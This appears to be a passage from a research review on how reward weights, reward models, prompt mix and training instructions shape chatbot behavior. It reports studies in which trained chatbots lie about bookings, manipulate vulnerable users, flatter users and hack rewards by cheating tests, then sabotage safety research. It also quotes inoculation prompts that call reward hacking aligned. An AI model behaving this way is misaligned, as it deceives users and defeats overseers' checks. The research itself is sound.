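With the ordinary reward, halving the weight barely changed how often answers ran too long. Between 0.75 and 0.5 the rate even fell slightly under both optimizers, though the test had only 30 questions with 16 answers each, so the gap between 2.1% and 2.5% is about two answers. Only the cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. At a weight of 0.5 the model almost never ran over, which is surprising if one looks only at the total rewards. A correct answer that runs over earns 1 point and a short wrong answer earns 0.5, so the model should run over whenever it needs the space to get the answer right.

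Liu and colleagues attribute this to brevity being much easier to learn than mathematics. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its length reward reached the maximum within about 100 updates, while its correctness fell. They conclude that a model often optimizes the easiest reward regardless of the weights. GRPO's normalization probably adds to this. When all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, only the length reward varies, so normalization cancels the length weight. Lowering that weight from 1.0 to 0.25 under GRPO still had some effect, steadily raising accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3%.

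Making the length reward conditional on correctness had a far larger effect than changing its weight. At a weight of 1.0 under GRPO, the share of over-long answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. The model could no longer get reward by giving up early with a short wrong answer. A disclosed list of components and weights could give "correctness, 1.0; length, 1.0" in both cases.

The conditional experiments are also the best evidence that weights can work as people expect. Once the easy reward depended on the hard one, every cut in the easy reward's weight made over-long answers more common under both optimizers. An outsider who knew about the condition could have predicted the direction of the effect, but its size would have been harder to predict. Under GDPO, the cut from 1.0 to 0.75 raised the share of over-long answers by 19.6 percentage points, and the next two cuts together raised it by 0.9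 points.

Large developers also use conditions like this. Bai and colleagues describe the post-training of LongCat-Flash, a large model from the Chinese company Meituan. The reward included a reward model's score for qualities such as fluency and coherence, and a score against a checklist of requirements. If the checklist score fell below 0.5, the developers capped the reward model's score at the checklist score, so that a fluent response could not make up for missing what the user had asked for.

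Adding a component can also change a behavior it doesn't measure. In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded programs for passing tests and, conditionally, for brevity. They then added a reward for running without errors. Under GRPO, the share of over-long answers on one set of problems rose from 5.2% to 11.2%, although the length reward hadn't changed. The share also rose on two other sets and fell slightly on a fourth.

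An independent test found that giving a reward component more weight can lower a model's score on that component. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two models under 48 configurations to turn written descriptions into business-process diagrams. An automated evaluator scored each diagram's syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.926 on syntax with equal weights, but only 0.662 when syntax had extra weight. The same change had little effect on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 0.881 compared with 0.888 under equal weights. Extra weight on readability raised Qwen's readability score from 0.923 to 0.946, as intended, but extra weight on faithfulness lowered its faithfulness score from 0.567 to 0.548.

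Some of these differences may be noise. Rombach and colleagues coded the equal weights in two mathematically equivalent ways, and Llama's syntax score was 0.926 with one and 0.869 with the other. Without the initial fine-tuning, the scores were 0.664 and 0.839. The fall of 0.264 after the extra weight on syntax is larger than either gap, but Qwen's changes of about 0.02 are much smaller. Each trained model also produced only one diagram per test description.

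### Rewards that rise and fall together

Reward components often overlap. If nearly every accurate response is also well formatted, a response that earns both rewards is credited twice for much the same thing. Olaleye and colleagues calculated how this overlap changes the effective weights when the optimizer rescales each reward and adds the results. They treat each set of weights as a vector, with one coordinate per reward, and measure the angle between the published and effective vectors. In their tool-calling experiments, the angle was 9.6 degrees with two rewards, 16.0 with three and 20.7 with four. In the two-reward case, published weights of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.5 for format acted like weights of 1.0 and about 0.73.

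Olaleye and colleagues point out that whether this counts as a distortion depends on what the developer meant by the weights. A developer might mean that each raw point of format is worth half a point of accuracy. Adding the raw rewards, as GRPO does, matches that intention, and the overlap needs no correction. If the developer instead means that format should count for 0.5 apart from anything it shares with accuracy, adding the raw rewards gives format more influence than intended. A weight could also mean how closely the total should follow each reward, which calls for a different correction. A list of weights doesn't show which meaning applies. The angles are also specific to this experiment, in which the researchers created much of the overlap by giving the other rewards only when accuracy was above zero.

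For developers who want to count the shared part once, Olaleye and colleagues tested a method called Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization, or WAS-PO. It transforms the rescaled rewards so that they are no longer correlated (statisticians call this whitening) and then applies the weights. The correction can go too far. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is the larger, the method trains the model to lower the second reward whenever their correlation exceeds

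2ab / (a² + b²).

For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, whitening gives the lower-weighted reward a negative multiplier once the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, it multiplies the rescaled rewards by 2.94 and −2.01. When two rewards nearly coincide, only the few responses that earn one and miss the other distinguish them. Whitening magnifies that difference in favor of the reward with the larger weight.

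This happened when the researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems. They gave accuracy a weight of 1.0 and format a weight of 0.3, and rewarded format only when the answer was correct. Over three runs, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, both rose to 0.86. The model could drop the required phrase without losing accuracy because the grader also accepted the last number in a response. The published weight on format would have been +0.3 throughout. In the tool-calling runs, some correlations were just as high, but format did not collapse this way. Olaleye and colleagues did not test safety rewards, but they advise against whitening a safety reward without a guard that keeps its effective weight from going negative.

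Bai and colleagues also whiten rewards, after a different kind of rescaling, but they add the results with equal weights. The reversal can't occur with two equally weighted rewards. Their LongCat-Flash experiment is the closest of these studies to training a chatbot, since its writing tasks combined a reward model, a checklist and a length reward. On a creative-writing benchmark, the model scored 82.5% after GRPO and 89.0% after their method. A smaller model from the same family did better with GRPO, scoring 26.1 compared with 21.5 for their method. An optimizer's effect on a small model may therefore not carry over to a large one, even in direction.

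*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes only the number that GRPO divides by. A reward with a large scale can dominate that number. In the paper's three-reward example, one reward accounts for 91.1% of the variance behind it. CorrGRPO instead divides by a number based on the correlations between rewards, which don't depend on the rewards' scales. All responses to a prompt share the same divisor, so the rewards keep the relative influence they had under GRPO, and only the strength of each prompt's update changes.

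The same rewards and weights can produce quite different behavior under different training algorithms. Hu and colleagues used two algorithms, GRPO and CorrGRPO, to train software agents with equal rewards for completing the user's task and for resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data the agent reads. They then tested the agents on a separate benchmark. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 64.75% of tasks that contained no attack. It completed 30.00% after training with GRPO and 59.75% after training with CorrGRPO.

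### Rewards that the model has almost mastered

A reward can keep influencing training long after the model has learned to earn it almost every time. Suppose 15 of 16 responses to a prompt have the right format. After GDPO rescales the format reward, the one failure gets −3.75, the largest single penalty in the group. A failure on a harder reward that half the responses earn gets only −0.97.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce a reward's weight as its average score approaches the maximum. They multiply the published weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of the maximum reward that the model already earns and γ sets the strength of the reduction. With γ = 1, a format reward at 95% of its maximum keeps 5% of its weight, while a correctness reward at 40% keeps 60%. If their published weights were equal, the correctness reward's effective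 weight would be 12 times the format reward's.

Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with several optimizers, using the same correctness and length rewards for each. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 47.8% before training, 33.2% after GRPO, 42.6% after GDPO and 49.9% after their own method. GRPO and GDPO therefore made the model's answers shorter but less accurate. Wang's method was more accurate than GDPO but produced longer answers, averaging 856 tokens compared with 487.

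*SAW* (2026) adjusts the weights during training according to how much each reward varies relative to its average, whereas Wang and colleagues look at how much of a reward remains to be earned. *SAW* reached 47.4% in the same comparison. With methods like these, a published weight is only the initial value, and an outsider would need the adjustment rule and a record of the scores to know what the weight became.

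The optimizer also determines which parts of a response get credit. GRPO and GDPO give every token in a response the same advantage, so a mistake in one word counts against all the others. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep GDPO's rewards and weights but direct each reward mainly to the tokens it concerns. They find these tokens by checking which of the model's token predictions change when it is given the information behind the score, such as an error message. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model writing database queries, this change raised average accuracy from 71.55% to 73.15%. For another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to follow instructions, it raised the score on one test from 35.70% to 38.87% but lowered the score on another from 55.33% to 53.50%.

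## Experiments that change the reward model behind a component's name

Most of the optimizer experiments used rewards that a program can compute. A program that compares an answer with the known one gives the same score no matter who wrote the program. No simple program can check whether a response is helpful, so developers train reward models to score helpfulness. The entry "helpfulness, 0.5" on a published list refers to a neural network, often with billions of parameters. Two teams that use the same name, weight and training data can train networks that give their highest scores to different responses.

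### Scores with no fixed zero or unit

A developer trains a reward model on comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses to a prompt. The developer takes a language model, replaces the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the model until its numbers predict the choices. Most developers connect the numbers to the choices with a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

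probability of picking A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives an even split. If A scores one point higher, people should pick A 73% of the time, and if A scores three points higher, they should pick it 95% of the time.

The formula contains only the difference between the scores, so scores of 2 and 1 fit the choices as well as scores of 102 and 101. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) explains that adding any constant to a reward model's scores, even a different one for each prompt, doesn't worsen the fit to the data. These shifts cancel in training, like any reward that depends only on the prompt, unless a developer compares the score with some other number. For instance, the effect of the cap in LongCat-Flash's training depends on where the reward model's zero lies.

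The unit of a reward model's score depends on how consistently raters choose. Suppose raters pick a warm response over a curt one 73% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices scores the warm response one point higher. If clearer instructions lead raters to pick it 95% of the time, the gap grows to three points. With a weight of 0.5, the warm response's advantage in the total reward rises from 0.5 to 1.5, even though neither response has changed.

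Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so it can learn any increasing transformation of the true reward. A correct ranking is enough to choose the best response by a single score, but a weighted sum also depends on how far apart the scores are. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes replacing a score with the logarithm of the probability of beating a reference response. With raw scores, raising a response from 0 to 2 points above the reference adds as much reward as raising it from 4 to 6. After the transformation, the first improvement adds 0.57 and the second adds 0.02. A developer could truthfully publish "helpfulness, 0.5" whether it used the raw scores or the transformed ones.

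### Twenty-five reward models from the same choices

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models can differ when their training is nearly identical. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's initial parameters and the sample of text it trains on. For each of three tasks, the researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times, again changing only the seed, which produced 25 reward models of each size per task. One task was to score the helpfulness of a digital assistant.

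The 25 helpfulness models did almost equally well on the usual test, predicting people's choices on new pairs. At each size, their accuracy had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The researchers then had each reward model pick its highest-scoring response from the same 16 and checked how often two models picked the same one.

| Reward model size (parameters) | Average accuracy on new pairs | Same pick, same pretraining seed | Same pick, different pretraining seeds |
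|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 66.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| 770 million | 68.5% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| 3 billion | 69.2% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Given the same 16 responses, reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones as best more than half the time at every size. Random picks would have matched about 6% of the time, so the models still had a lot in common. Different picks may also both be good, since the 16 may include several good responses. At the largest size, the picked response scored 1.51 points above an average response according to the model that picked it, and 1.23 points above according to models with other pretraining seeds. About four-fifths of the apparent improvement therefore remained when other models scored the response, and the rest appeared only in the scores of the model that picked it.

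On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled new summaries every 2,000 updates and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings grew less alike as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the base policy was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Training moves the policy toward responses unlike those that people compared, and the comparisons do little to determine how the reward models score such responses.

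Changing the reward model can change a chatbot's habits in ways that someone reading the training data would not expect. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, and the share was the same among the responses people picked and those they rejected, so the data showed no preference for lists. After reinforcement learning with three of the five reward models tested, roughly half of the responses contained lists.

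Developers can combine several reward models so that their individual errors partly cancel. When Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five large models with different pretraining seeds and picked the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat the base policy's 90.0% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single model. But averaging can't remove an error that all the models share, and the combined helpfulness score also led to lists in about half of the responses. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that cautious ways of combining five reward models, such as taking the lowest score, practically eliminated the harm from optimizing too strongly for the reward score when choosing among responses. But a larger reward model stood in for human judgment in their experiments, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained on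 choices made by people.

Reward models can also disagree when they share a base model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten on the same data, changing only the final scoring part of the same Gemma model each time. The ten scores for the same response had an average variance above 4 in every category of test prompt. Some of this spread may come from arbitrary shifts in the zero point, which would not affect the chatbot's training.

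### Values inherited from the base model

Switching to another company's base model is a bigger change than switching random seeds. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom".

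To test whether this pattern was general, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored words from lists that psychologists had validated for two broad dimensions of value. Agency covers individual goals (success, freedom, ability), and communion covers relationships (love, family, friendship). When asked about the best thing, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Even in the Llama group, the top ten answers included more communion words than agency words, 3.7 to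 2.3 on average. The Gemma group averaged 5 communion words and no agency words. The groups also differed on words for authority, fairness, care, loyalty and sanctity.

The same contrast appears in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give these words before reward model training. Christian and colleagues also inverted the exponential formula to calculate the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. This implied reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairs of models they compared, which included Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters.

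More comparisons reduce the inherited difference, but slowly. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Using a different dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and concluded that it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the gap. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further toward communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with either of the others.

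A striking gap between Llama and Gemma also remained in reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method keeps the base model's ability to generate text, which may have helped preserve the bias. Ordinary training on as much data might therefore leave a smaller gap.

One-word answers are also very different from advice about a food truck, and Christian and colleagues didn't train chatbots on the word scores. Still, an outsider can't tell from the name "helpfulness" which language model the reward model started from. If a developer builds both the chatbot and the reward model on the same base model, the base model's leanings can enter training twice, through the responses the chatbot tends to generate and through the scores they receive.

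### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Razin and colleagues proved that a policy can improve very slowly under an accurate reward model, and they also measured the effect. They treated one open reward model as the true reward, trained other reward models on its choices, and built one more that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together. They then used each of these reward models to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than one that ranked only 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly.

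An imperfect reward model did better than the true reward for the first couple of passes through the prompts. Across the reward models tested, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation partly reflects the reward model that the researchers built to be accurate and slow. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where gains from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse.

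The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose one reward model gives high scores only to responses that question a sales forecast, and another only to responses that ask how the user would cope if the business failed. A base policy that often questions forecasts but almost never asks about failure will change quickly under the forecast scorer and hardly at all under the failure scorer. The failure scorer works better for a base policy with the opposite habits. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward varied from one language model to another. The least accurate of the four on a public leaderboard gave the most varied scores for every policy. Its score rose more during training than any other reward model's did, but this didn't lead to a higher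 true reward.

### Training too hard on an imperfect scorer

Researchers speak of overoptimization when a policy's score keeps rising after its responses have stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. Because human ratings were expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized a policy against a smaller model, the gold score at first rose and later fell. When they sampled n responses and kept the highest-scoring one, the change in gold score followed

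gain = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the divergence from the base policy, and a and b are numbers that depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the last d becomes log d.

Suppose two reward models are named "helpfulness" and both have a = 1, but b is 0.2 for one and 0.4 for the other. With b = 0.2, the gain peaks when the developer keeps the best of about 1,400 responses. With b = 0.4, the gain peaks at the best of about 12 and falls back to zero by 1,400. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons each reduced overoptimization. They also found that, for a similar improvement, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the base policy than picking the best of n did. An outsider therefore can't use a published divergence from the base policy to compare developers who optimize in different ways.

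Training a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods.

In 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the data behind a reward model. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

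√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence from the base policy. Once K passes about log M, the comparisons can't support any further gain, and more optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data raises this limit very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M, the number of comparisons, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. A curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain when the gold model's choices were free of noise, and about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels were flipped. They picked or reweighted responses from a fixed sample, without human raters or reinforcement learning, so the theory does not yet give a stopping point for a deployed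 chatbot. Still, it suggests that a developer who publishes β or the divergence should also publish M.

Training against an imperfect reward model can make response quality rise and then fall, but other patterns are possible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that quality can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. An error that shifts every score equally cancels out, so the result depends on which behaviors the errors favor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists sycophantic agreement, padding and fabricated reasoning among the behaviors that raise a policy's score without improving its responses.

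### What releasing the reward model would settle

A developer could remove much of this uncertainty by releasing the reward model itself. Outsiders could then score any response directly instead of guessing the reward model's zero, its unit or its base model's influence. To see whether "user approval" favors flattery about the food truck, they could compare the scores of a candid response and a flattering one. With several hundred such pairs, they could check whether the result holds across topics.

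Outsiders could also find problems no one had thought to look for. In their 2025 search, Christian and colleagues found that open reward models gave systematically low scores to words for groups such as Black people, Jews and gay people. They suggest this may be an unintended result of training the models to penalize harmful text. No one could have inferred these low scores from a list of component names and weights.

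Releasing the reward model would still leave the base policy, the prompts and the length of training unknown. Razin and colleagues compared four reward models that anyone could download, and which one was best depended on the policy.

Even a complete record of responses and rewards may not be enough to predict a chatbot's behavior. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of the open model OLMo-2 on the same stored responses with the same rewards, and the outcomes differed. The rewards were random, an extreme case, but the result shows that a reward's effect also depends on the model being trained.

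Chance in training also affects a chatbot's behavior. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with a reward for accuracy and three times with a reward for faithful reasoning, changing only the random seed among runs with the same reward. On a measure of how far behavior depended on reasoning, the accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The spread between runs was larger than the difference between the rewards. Three runs of each is a small sample, but an outsider who repeated a developer's training once, with the released reward model and the same settings except for the seed, could get a noticeably different chatbot.

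## Experiments that change the training data and the instructions around a reward

An outsider with a copy of the reward model still wouldn't know whose approval the developer had collected, what instructions came with the training prompts, or how often each kind of prompt appeared. Researchers have changed each of these while keeping the reward's definition fixed, and often got very different models.

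### The same thumbs-up from different users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn good ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. After each round, they trained the chatbot toward the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

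The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In the first, users described a temptation, such as going back to heroin, and gave good ratings if the chatbot encouraged them. In the second, users asked for a booking, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. In the third, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping a transplant medication, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their views. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to endorse drug use, report bookings it hadn't made, leave out the risks of harmful choices and agree with extreme opinions.

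In those experiments, every user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. Williams and colleagues ran the first setup again with only 2% of users "gameable" in this way. Each conversation began with a short memory of the user that included character traits. The chatbot learned to encourage harm among the 2% and to treat everyone else normally. In one test, a chef named Mateo wrote that he kept losing his temper with his staff and his wife. When the memory described him as independent, the chatbot praised his courage and offered to explore the causes of his stress. When it described him as gullible, the chatbot told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

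Under the exponential formula, a chatbot can learn to give harmful encouragement to the 2% of users who are gameable, even though it earns less than sound advice from the other 98%. Suppose it earns 1 point more than sound advice from a gameable user and 1 point less from anyone else, the base policy gives it 1% of the time, and β is 5. If the memory lets the chatbot tell the two groups apart, the rate rises to 60% with gameable users and falls below 0.01% with the rest. The rate across all users is then 1.2%, so a test that averages over users would find almost no change. If the developer leaves the memory out of training, the chatbot is trained on only the average difference, −0.96, and the rate falls below 0.01% for everyone. The approval component, its weight and the users are the same in both cases.

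Standard tests missed the behavior. On one sycophancy benchmark, where higher scores are worse, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training in which 2% of users were gameable.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed in examples from public safety datasets, but this did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when the examples made up to 75% of the training data. It did lower the score on the same sycophancy benchmark to 0.06, so the model looked safer than the original while behaving much worse. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filtered chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it warned one user that reading subtitles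 through a whole film festival could be tiring.

An entry such as "user approval, 0.1" therefore describes different incentives depending on who does the rating and what information the chatbot has about them. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. With real users, it may have a memory of past conversations.

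*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports related problems in real ratings from a production chatbot. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and thanks are common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a scorer could do well by recognizing the use instead of judging the response. The chatbot's team decided not to use predicted thumbs-up as a direct reward in reinforcement learning and kept it as one of several scores for ranking sampled responses.

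Williams and colleagues trained only on feedback from simulated users, while a commercial developer would probably combine user feedback with other signals. Simulated users can also be poor stand-ins for people. When researchers in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) asked simulated users to say "please" and "thank you" less often, 11 of 18 test tasks moved to a different difficulty category. The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that a small group of users can shape what a chatbot learns, but they don't measure how many users of a commercial chatbot reward bad advice.

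### What the training instructions change

What a model learns from one prompt carries over to others, but the exponential formula can't predict how much. In 2025, two groups found that adding a single sentence to the training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, could greatly change what carries over.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The trained model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. The researchers repeated the training with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. When tested without that sentence, the new model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. They suggest that the sentence already makes Spanish the expected response,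 so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits.

The same approach also works on emergent misalignment, a more worrying behavior in which models that learn to write insecure code without telling the user sometimes become hostile or deceptive in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, and the models still learned to write insecure code. A placebo sentence about writing code for users did not have this effect.

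Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested sycophancy in a separate paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic conversations in which the user always proposed a correct solution and the model praised and confirmed it. The trained model also confirmed wrong solutions. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. To predict how sycophantic the model would be, an outsider would need the exact wording of the training prompts.

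Both groups fine-tuned models on fixed examples, so no reward was involved. The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning is a study of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scorer instead of doing the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes this November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the system prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the wider misalignment did not appear.

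Jose and Stastny reproduced this result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a model could earn the reward only by cheating, for instance by exiting the program before the tests ran. The reward was the same in every run, but in some runs they added a few sentences to the system prompt, including "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case." They scored each model's misalignment by averaging ten measures, such as whether it would frame a colleague for a trading violation. Five models that learned to cheat without the added sentences scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with those sentences scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

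The wider misalignment was modest to begin with. Learning to cheat raised the average misalignment score from 0.265 to 0.298 when Jose and Stastny left out one test that critics consider unrealistic.

They also tried to teach the model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than any of the five models not trained on the documents. The same reward therefore did more harm to a model that expressed the approved opinion, although an outsider who had questioned that model before reinforcement learning would have expected it to do less.

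An earlier attempt with other open models did not reproduce the benefit of inoculation. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model six times, each time with a different instruction about cheating. The model learned to cheat every time, and runs with inoculation prompts produced the most misaligned behavior on two of the tests. Each instruction was used in only one run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

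Golechha and colleagues also published their reward weights, 4.0 for passing the tests and 1.0 for the format of the reasoning. Two Olmo models learned about the cheats from synthetic documents and then trained under these weights with different random seeds. One framed a colleague in 65% of test conversations and the other in 39%. A third Olmo model of the same size, which learned about the cheats from its prompt instead, did so in 18%.

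Even when inoculation works, it may hide a behavior instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), system prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, including harmless prompts and some with the opposite meaning, brought the misaligned behavior back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings the behavior back more strongly when the model's internal activity is closer to its activity under the inoculation prompt.

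*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) summarizes a related objection from Riché and Warncke that a model trained with a fixed instruction may tie everything it learns to that instruction. Removing the instruction for testing would then weaken any learned behavior, wanted or not. The placebo results suggest this isn't the whole explanation, since the placebo was also present in training and absent in testing. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than relevant ones.

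These experiments show that the same reward and weight can teach a model different general habits, depending on the text around the training prompts. The size of the effect in a commercial chatbot is unknown, and results from open models already conflict. Commercial developers do use inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny note that Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses in training, explicitly includes it.

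### The prompt mix as a hidden weight

Developers can apply a reward component to only some prompts. A correctness check needs a known answer, and a developer might score user approval only on requests for personal advice. A list such as "correctness, 0.5; user approval, 0.5" doesn't show how many prompts each component covers.

Suppose that flattering responses score 0.2 lower than candid ones on correctness on every prompt, and 1 point higher on approval on prompts where the developer scores approval. After weighting, flattery loses 0.1 on every prompt and gains 0.5 on those with an approval score. Suppose also that the base policy flatters 30% of the time and β is 5.

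If approval applies to every prompt, flattery has a net advantage of 0.4. If approval applies to only 5% of prompts, its average contribution is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and flattery has a net disadvantage of 0.075. The resulting behavior depends on whether the model learns one general habit or responds differently to prompts with and without the approval reward.

| Prompts with an approval score | What the model learns | Flattery on those prompts | Flattery on other prompts |
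|---|---|---|---|
| All | One habit | 76.0% | – |
| 5% | One habit | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| 5% | A separate habit for each kind | 76.0% | 20.6% |

If the model learns one general habit, the same published weights can make flattery more than twice as common or make it rarer. The developer would have to raise approval's weight from 0.5 to 10 to give it the same average influence when it is scored on 5% of prompts as when it is scored on all of them. If the model learns separate habits, people who ask for personal advice get as much flattery as if approval were scored on every prompt, even if it is scored on only a small share. Real models fall somewhere in between. A reward can also affect prompts it never scored, as OpenAI found in 2026 with a reward meant for a single chatbot personality.

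In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the prompt mix. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, several times with the same reward model, optimizer and number of prompts (5,000), changing only where the prompts came from. They tested each trained model on competition mathematics and on open-ended requests. For the open-ended requests, another language model judged whether each response beat a reference model's, and the researchers adjusted the win rate for response length.

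| Source of training prompts | Mathematics (MATH500) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many fields | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | 78.6% | 54.0% |
| Chat | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Changing the source of the prompts barely affected mathematics scores, but the score on open-ended requests ranged from 34.3% to 61.2%. In all four cases, a disclosed list of reward components would have had one entry, the reward model. When Yin and colleagues kept the chat prompts and switched to either of two smaller reward models, the score on open-ended requests fell to about 54%. In this experiment, the choice of prompts mattered more than the choice among three reward models, though all three came from the same family and were trained on the same comparisons.

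The order of training mattered too. Yin and colleagues trained one model first on questions from many fields, with a program checking the answers, and then on chat with the reward model. It scored 50.1% on open-ended requests, compared with 60.4% when the two stages were reversed. An outsider who knew both rewards and both sets of prompts would still have needed to know the order to predict the score.

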